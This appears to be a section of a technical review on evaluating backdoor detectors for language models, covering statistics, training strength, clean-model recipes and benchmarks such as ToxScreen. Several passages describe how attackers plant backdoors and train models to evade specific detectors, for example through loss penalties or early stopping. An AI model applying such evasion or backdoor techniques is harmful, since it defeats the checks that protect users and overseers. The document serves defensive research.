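### Pooled, averaged and worst-case results

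The same question arises when a study combines results for several attack types into one number. Suppose detector A catches every triggered prompt for four attack types and none for a fifth, while detector B catches 80% for each of the five.

| | Average of the five recalls | Pooled, 100 prompts per type | Pooled, 1,000 prompts for the fifth type | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 80% | 80% | 29% | 0% |
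| Detector B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A's pooled recall depends on how many prompts of each type the tester wrote, and would be 94% with only 25 prompts of the fifth type. A pooled rate is appropriate if the test has the same mix of attacks as the operator expects, or if recall is so similar across types that the mix doesn't matter. Averaging the recall rates for each type gives every type equal weight, which is appropriate if the attacker chooses a type without knowing which detector is in use.

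Attackers can often pick the trigger that a detector catches least often, because they choose the trigger before they poison the model and can first test it against any published detector. Against such an attacker, detector A is useless, while detector B still catches 80% of triggered prompts. The worst-case result is therefore the right summary for a detector whose design is public.

If the attacker doesn't know which detector is in use, the choice between them depends on the consequences of a single miss or a single alarm. Suppose the attacker picks one of the five types at random and sends ten triggered prompts. Detector A has an 80% chance of catching all ten and a 20% chance of missing all ten. If detector B misses prompts independently, it has an 89% chance of missing at least one, but it is almost certain to catch at least one. B is therefore better for an operator who would withdraw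 the model after the first confirmed alarm, while A is better for one who can't tolerate a single successful attack, provided attackers don't learn which type it misses.

On Qwen, an average of 3.7% of attacks got past Groundedness Drift, but an attacker who knew about SOS and AG News could have raised that to 50%. On Llama, CleanGen's recall averages 82% over the 15 cells with the shell command, with a minimum of 48%. Including the other two target texts lowers the minimum to 6.5%.

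Worst-case figures tend to be too low because each is the minimum of many noisy results. If a detector's true recall is 95% for each of 15 attacks and the tester uses 100 prompts for each, the lowest measured recall will be about 91% on average. A study that tests more attacks will tend to report a lower minimum for an equally good detector. The tester can correct for this by running the worst attack again on fresh prompts and reporting the second result.

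### Comparing two detectors on the same prompts

Suppose that two detectors have the same false positive rate and are run on the same 100 triggered prompts. The first misses 5 and the second misses 10. It would be wrong to treat these as two separate samples, because a prompt that is hard for one detector may be hard for the other. The tester should count the prompts in four groups:

| | Second detector catches | Second detector misses |
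|---|---|---|
| First detector catches | 87 | 8 |
| First detector misses | 3 | 2 |

McNemar's test uses only the 11 prompts on which the detectors disagree. As *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, explains in an appendix, prompts on which both succeed or both fail carry no information about which is better. If the detectors were equally good, each of the 11 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 3 to 8 in either direction:

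p = 2 · (1 + 11 + 55 + 165) / 2¹¹ = 464 / 2,048 ≈ 0.23

The numbers in brackets are how many ways 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the 11 prompts can favour the second detector. A result at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time, so the test gives little reason to prefer the first detector, even though it missed half as many prompts, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good. With 300 prompts in the same proportions, the split would be 9 to 24 and p would be about 0.014.

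The result depends on how many misses the two detectors share, which can't be calculated from their recalls alone. If the second detector had missed the same five prompts as the first and five others, the split would be 0 to 5 and p would be 0.06. If they had shared no misses, the split would be 5 to 10 and p would be 0.30. Readers can run the test themselves only if a study publishes the four counts or the verdict on each prompt.

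This exact calculation is best when there are few disagreements. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of AI-written text, uses it for fewer than 25 disagreements and a standard approximation for 25 or more. The same test works for false alarms, with benign prompts in place of triggered ones. If the thresholds aren't matched, the tester needs both results.

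A small p-value from this test applies only to the poisoned model that received the prompts. Studies with several tasks or attacks sometimes pool all the outcomes before testing, as *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does for models that control robots. Pooling five attacks with 100 prompts each gives 500 prompts, and a modest difference may then look highly significant. But those prompts went to only five models, and BEAT's results show how much recall can vary from one model to the next. For a claim about an attack type in general, the sample size is the number of models, not the number of prompts.

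### Many cells and few seeds

When each trained model counts as one observation, a study often provides little evidence. If two detectors are equally good, there is still a 25% chance (2/2³) that one will beat the other on all three of a study's training runs. It takes at least six runs, all with the same winner, to bring this chance below 5%. BEAT's recall also varied widely between runs, at 100%, 73% and 23% on the three final CTBA checkpoints. A standard 95% interval for the mean is 65% plus or minus 97 percentage points, which includes every possible recall from 0% to 100%.

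A large table of comparisons will contain some striking differences by chance. Comparing ConfGuard with each of its three rivals in all 15 combinations of trigger and data set takes 45 tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, about two on average would fall below p = 0.05, and the chance of at least one would be 90%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Signs of Struggle* (2025), a study of how to recognise distorted thinking in text, made three pairwise comparisons and so required p to be below 0.0167. One comparison passed, with a p-value of 0.0046. For 15 comparisons, the limit would be 0.0033, and two detectors would have to disagree at least ten times to get below it, even if every disagreement favoured the same one. *Maya a1* (2026), which studies whether the order of answer options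 affects a model's choice, made ten comparisons without a correction. Instead, it required both p below 0.01 and a difference of at least five percentage points, criteria set in advance. Ten tests at that level still have a nearly 10% chance of producing at least one false finding, though the minimum difference reduces it.

ConfGuard's large advantages over ONION and CleanGen on those particular models would remain after any such correction. Finer readings of the table, such as which writing style CleanGen handles worst, are less secure because Wang and colleagues report one figure per cell, with no spread over repeated training runs. Their longer table includes a cell that looks like an accident, since nothing in ONION's design would explain it. ONION's recall for the poetry trigger on UltraChat is 18% and 20% with two of the target texts but 90% with the hidden button, where its false positive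 rate is 52%.

The weak result for Groundedness Drift, an AUROC of 0.749, is the lowest of 40 averages, so it is the one most likely to reflect some bad luck. It is too far from the others to be explained by the choice of test prompts, but one unusual training run could explain it. Training ten more Qwen models on AG News with SOS triggers would show whether that is what happened.

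## Why results may not carry over to other attacks and models

More training runs of the same kind would make a table of results by attack type more precise, but they would not show how a detector performs when an attacker plants the same backdoor with less aggressive training, when a clean model was trained by a different method, or when the attacker has studied the detector.

### How strongly the model learns the backdoor

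In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) varied only how intensely models trained on the same attacks. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-Base, an older text classifier, using film reviews (SST-2) and posts labelled for hate speech (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained each attack at three intensities, which differed in the share of poisoned examples, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and when training stopped.

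| Training | Poisoned examples | Learning rate | Training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | when attack success reaches 70% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | when attack success reaches 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 passes over the data |

The moderate setting represents the defaults most benchmarks use. All three detectors in the study are model-level. DBS and PICCOLO search for a string that makes the model misclassify clean texts. Meta Classifier uses summary statistics of each layer's weights, such as the average and the spread. Yan and colleagues trained it on 100 clean and backdoored models with default settings.

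The next table gives the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over the three triggers.

| Detector | Data set | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | HSOL | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| | SST-2 | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| PICCOLO | HSOL | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| | SST-2 | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Meta Classifier | HSOL | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| | SST-2 | 50% | 73% | 33% |

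Meta Classifier detected every moderately trained model on HSOL and none of the aggressively trained ones. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of detector, trigger and data set. But on SST-2 with the rare word as the trigger, PICCOLO's detection rate rose from 5% for moderate training to 93% for aggressive training. A detector's result at the default training strength is therefore not a reliable upper limit on its results at other strengths.

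The attacker loses little by changing the strength. The aggressive backdoors worked on 100% of triggered texts in five of the six settings, more often than the moderate ones, and accuracy on clean texts hardly changed. The conservative backdoors were slightly less effective, with success rates from 74% to 91%.

Yan and colleagues examined one of the attacks to find out why the detectors failed. After conservative training, a search could still reach the real trigger, but the model's loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so the detector would probably not recognise it as a trigger. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, so the search had no gradient to follow towards it. Aggressive training also moved the weights far from those of the models Meta Classifier was trained on.

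All these figures are recall. The study gives false positive rates only for a separate standard benchmark, where they were 17% for DBS, 4% for PICCOLO and zero for Meta Classifier. The moderate and conservative detection rates for single triggers are all multiples of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 models. The fall from 100% to zero is much too large to be due to chance, but a five-point change could come from a single model. The pattern also appeared in a newer model, Llama 3.2 1B, where Meta Classifier caught 77% of moderate backdoors, 17% of conservative ones and 7% of aggressive ones.

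The experiment did not include prompt-level detectors, and Yan and colleagues suggest that defences that watch for a backdoor while the model is in use could be more reliable. But there is reason to expect the same weakness in them, because BEAT's recall varied from 4% to 100% between checkpoints of a single model, and ConfGuard's design depends directly on training strength. Wang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training examples in their main experiment and had the models always output the most likely token. Under that rule, a backdoored model writes the whole malicious command as long as each token is more likely than its alternatives. A probability of 0.95 for each token is enough, and that is below ConfGuard's cutoff of 0.99. An attacker who stopped training early enough could in principle have a backdoor that always works and that ConfGuard never flags.

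### Clean models from another training recipe

Training choices change clean models too, which can invalidate a false positive rate. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar gives an example from a model-level detector that never runs the suspect model. The detector subtracts a trusted clean model's weight changes from the suspect's, then measures how strongly the remainder acts on each token in the vocabulary, compared with the usual value for pairs of clean models. The threshold is the highest score among clean models that were not used to set those usual values.

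The detector flagged every backdoored model in the study and, at first, no clean ones, but those clean models were all trained with the same recipe. When Khilar trained two clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, they scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so the detector flagged both.

The subtraction is probably the cause. A low learning rate produces small weight changes, so subtracting the trusted model's normal-sized changes leaves mostly the trusted model's changes with the sign reversed. Pairs of normally trained clean models never produce this, so the detector treats it as abnormal. Khilar describes this problem for layers that training left unchanged, and small changes should cause a milder form of it.

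The correction rescales each model's changes, layer by layer, to the median size among clean models before subtracting. The corrected detector flagged none of six clean models, while the original had flagged two. It still flagged every backdoored model in the same run of 50 suspects.

With zero false alarms in six models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. The six also include the two models that had revealed the problem, so the correction needs a test on new ones. The correction deals with only one difference between training recipes, the size of the changes, so a model trained on different layers or data might still cause a false alarm. The margin for error was also narrower on other base models. The lowest-scoring backdoored model scored 2.2 times the threshold on SmolLM2, the model used for most of the development, but 1.34 times on Qwen, where the threshold came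 from a single clean model.

Lelle (2026) reports a more extreme case in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. A LoRA adapter is a small file of extra weights that customises a base model, and its rank determines how many weights it contains. Lelle trained clean and backdoored adapters for a classifier that detects malicious instructions, then scored them by how unevenly the weight changes were spread across the model. At each of three ranks, every backdoored adapter scored higher than every clean one, giving an AUROC of 1.000. Yet the threshold set at rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. Only three clean adapters appear to have been tested at rank 32, but a failure on all three is hard to dismiss.

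The AUROC did not show the problem because it compares scores only within one rank. A defender can easily correct for rank by reading it from the adapter's settings file and calibrating separately for each value. Base model size was harder to correct for. When Lelle moved from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one, the AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.65, and a new threshold cannot fix a score that no longer separates the groups. The larger model's score depended more on the random starting point of training than on the number of poisoned examples.

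Lelle's second detector ran each adapter on prompts with various prefixes added and measured how often the prefixes changed the classification. Its threshold carried over from the smaller model to the larger one without adjustment, but the detector was less robust to the choice of trigger. One of its two statistics measures whether a single prefix stands out, and it failed entirely when Lelle changed the trigger from a reference to a technical standard to a longer phrase of common words.

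Prompt-level detectors are easier to recalibrate for a new model because users can run benign prompts through that model and set the threshold from the results, whereas a model-level detector's threshold has to come from other models. Recalibration restores the false positive rate on prompts like those in the calibration set, but it does not restore recall if triggered and benign prompts are harder to tell apart on the new model.

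### Target behaviours that the detector has not seen

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that many backdoors might share. They trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts using the ten sparse-autoencoder features that a jailbreak backdoor changed most, then applied it to backdoors with other target behaviours. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and 100 clean versions of the same prompts with the trigger removed.

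The behaviours included refusing harmless requests, printing a fixed threat ("Watching") and giving unsafe advice when the prompt named a particular country. The password-locked model refused everything until the prompt contained the password. The table shows the average AUROC of a random forest, one of the two kinds of classifier tested, across six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The last column gives the average for the best single feature.

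| Target behaviour | Random forest, average | Lowest and highest of the six models | Best single feature, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.76 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Refusal | 0.74 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Password-locking | 0.69 | 0.46 to 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Wrong sentiment label | 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Country-dependent advice | 0.64 | 0.49 to 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Watching | 0.61 | 0.21 to 0.74 | 0.73 |
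| Wrong sentiment label, planted by weight editing (one model) | 0.52 | | 0.52 |

Results transfer to other behaviours to some extent, but this varies greatly between models. For refusal, the AUROC is 0.90 on Qwen3-8B and 0.50, no better than chance, on Llama-3.1-8B. Even the better results are modest for a detector. If scores for triggered and benign prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.78 would catch about 30% of triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate.

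It is unclear how much of this was a test on unseen behaviours. In the main text, Mahmoud and colleagues write that they trained the classifier only on the jailbreak backdoor and applied it to the others without retraining. An appendix instead describes classifiers trained on features "from each backdoored model". If the appendix is right, each classifier may have learned from the behaviour it was tested on. The random forest averages 0.69 on the three behaviours used earlier in the study to select shared features (jailbreak, password-locking and Watching) and 0.68 on the other fine-tuned behaviours. These similar scores could mean that backdoors share a mechanism or that each classifier was trained on the behaviour it was tested on.

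The study's summary figures are also somewhat favourable. The average of 0.784 for Qwen3-8B includes jailbreak, which the main text describes as the training behaviour, and leaves out the weight-editing backdoor. Replacing jailbreak with that backdoor lowers the average to 0.72. For each of the six models, the study also reports the average from whichever classifier did better, which was the support vector machine for three models and the random forest for the other three. A defender would need labelled triggered prompts to make that choice. The result for the best single feature has the same problem if the researchers picked the feature separately for each behaviour, although the effect of luck is limited, since the best of ten useless features tested on 200 prompts would typically have an AUROC of about 0.56.

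Six of the seven backdoors were planted by fine-tuning with LoRA, and the seventh by editing the model's weights directly. On the edited model, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.523, which is indistinguishable from chance with this many prompts. It scored 0.76 when the same target behaviour was planted in the same base model by fine-tuning, so the method of planting mattered more here than the behaviour. In another case, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on harmless examples that linked the year 2027 with Israeli topics, after which it favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features also did not respond strongly to this backdoor or give reliable control over it.

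Each base model has its own autoencoder, with between 16,000 and 131,000 features, and features with the same number in different autoencoders do not correspond. A classifier trained on one base model therefore cannot be used on another. A defender would have to plant a known backdoor in each new base model and train a classifier on it before looking for unknown backdoors.

### Attackers who know the detector

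An attacker who knows how a detector works can train the model to avoid it. Liu and Zou tried this against Groundedness Drift by training Qwen to give the attacker's label for triggered news articles and an explanation grounded in the article. At a false positive budget of 10%, the detector missed 69% to 92% of these attacks, depending on the attack type. With ordinary backdoors on the same model and data set, it missed 10% or less for three of the four types, even at a stricter budget of 5%.

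Liu and Zou's follow-up check on quoted evidence, Unsupported Groundedness, helped, but 46% to 63% of attacks still passed at the 10% budget, and 43% to 51% passed at 20%. They conclude that the check may help choose which cases a person should review but is too weak to block attacks automatically. The check relies on answers from the compromised model, and the quoted evidence may contain the trigger.

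For three of the four attack types, the AUROC of Groundedness Drift also fell below 0.5, so explanations for triggered articles now looked better grounded than those for benign ones. An operator could not have noticed this from the false positive rate, because the threshold depends only on benign prompts.

Khilar's weight-based method did no better against an informed attacker. Khilar added the method's score for the trigger to the training loss, so that training would lower it. The method identified the trigger in both models trained without this penalty, but in none of the eight trained with it. Every backdoor still worked on all triggered prompts, and accuracy on ordinary prompts was unchanged. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each model, but other tokens scored higher in other parts. Reporting the top candidate from every part would have found the trigger, but it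 is unknown how many false alarms this would produce.

### A benchmark with many kinds of backdoor

Testing a detector on a broader collection of backdoors makes it less likely that it succeeds only on the examples its designers had in mind. *ToxScreen* covers roughly 800 backdoored models, built from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include the token "pls", a phrase about the year, references to Joe Biden, Generation Z slang and any discussion of Elon Musk. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about one person. Poisoned examples make up 10% of the training data for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest. Each configuration also has a clean model trained on the same data without the poisoned examples.

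Of the five earlier benchmarks the researchers list, only two vary the share of poisoned examples, and none varies the trigger's position in the prompt. Results from Yan and colleagues suggest that failing to vary the share of poisoned examples matters.

The benchmark measures whether a defender can recover the trigger, not whether a detector flags triggered prompts. Its most successful method tried each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the target behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. These results overstate what a defender could do, because the researchers included the real trigger among the candidates.

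Many other tokens also ranked high, as in the experiments that Hughes and colleagues described on LessWrong. In one Llama model, a typical random token led to compliance with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model trained to classify prompts, 97% of random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe, so it meant very little that the trigger ranked first. The researchers conclude that "no method reliably surfaces every backdoor", although a model that almost any token can jailbreak is itself suspicious.

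Some of the failures come from weak backdoors rather than the search method. Even the strongest backdoors meant to make answers more negative succeeded on only 5% of triggered prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest one. It would be unfair to count such a model as a missed backdoor. Anyone who uses the collection should report results for all the models and, separately, for those whose attack success rate exceeds a minimum set beforehand.

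The models would suit a prompt-level test because each has a matched clean version, but the prompts would need careful labeling. In a Llama model trained to respond to phrases about Biden, the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%, so prompts with those names should not count as benign.

### Designs that test whether results generalise

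Leaving out one attack type suits detectors that learn from examples of attacks. The tester trains the detector on all types but one, tests it on the missing type, and repeats this until each type has been left out once. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies this method to a related problem, detecting attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. In each round, the researchers kept one of four attack types out of training and validation. They also divided the benign prompts into separate training, validation and test sets. Each test had about 2,000 cases, half of them attacks. Recall was at least 99.9% for every missing type, with no false alarms.

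This shows that the detector did not need examples of a family to recognise it. It is weaker evidence about families that nobody has published. Even if the four families were a random sample, detecting all four would be compatible with missing about half of all families. The benign test prompts also came from the same pool as the training prompts, so the absence of false alarms is little evidence of how the detector would handle benign prompts from other sources.

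The tester can also check the benign side by leaving out whole data sets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that one classifier of malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.997 on test prompts from the data sets it was trained on, but 0.912 on prompts from a data set left out of its training. The chance that it rated a random benign prompt as more suspicious than a random malicious one therefore rose from 0.3% to 8.8%.

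Many backdoor detectors never train on triggered prompts, so no attack type can be held out of their training. But their designers still see results on certain attacks while choosing the method and its settings. The equivalent of a held-out test for these detectors is to finish the design and then test it on an attack type not used during development.

The tester plants each backdoor with weak, default and strong training, and reports recall together with the attack success rate. If recall stays high at all three strengths, the result does not depend on one convenient setting, at least within the range tested. If recall falls, the tester can use the attack success rate to tell whether the backdoor stopped working or the detector missed a working one. The design does not cover attackers who change the training data or add a training penalty aimed at the detector. Such a penalty requires a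 separate test for each detector.

Testers should repeat the test on clean models that differ in learning rate, adapter rank, training data and base model. For a model-level detector, they should keep the original threshold and check whether the false positive rate carries over. For a prompt-level detector, they should run the same benign prompts through each clean model twice, once with the original threshold and once after recalibration. Comparing the two results shows whether users can install the detector as it is or have to calibrate it first.

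Writing down the threshold, scoring rule and choice of classifier before the test prevents testers from adjusting them to suit the results. *ToxScreen* shows why this matters. One of its methods measures how far a candidate token suppresses the model's refusal mechanism. The stated cutoff is a ratio of 0.70, but the main results use 0.80. The change may be harmless, but readers can't tell whether the results influenced it.

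A fixed threshold makes results on new attacks or models believable, provided the attacks or models really are new, but it does not make a test broad. Khilar wrote down the full method before applying it to new triggers and was careful about what counted as new. The method identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors that counted towards the main result. Six of these used triggers from experiments that had shaped the choice of layers, so eight models, with four different triggers, were new to the whole method.

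The four designs fit into one experiment. Five attack types at three training strengths, with three training runs each, require 45 backdoored models. Adding three clean models from each of four recipes brings the total to 57. Few detector studies train this many, although Liu and Zou trained 120 for their main comparison, all with 10% of the examples poisoned. Spreading a similar number over several strengths and recipes would take about as much compute, and the tester would learn much more about how a detector performs on models they have not seen.
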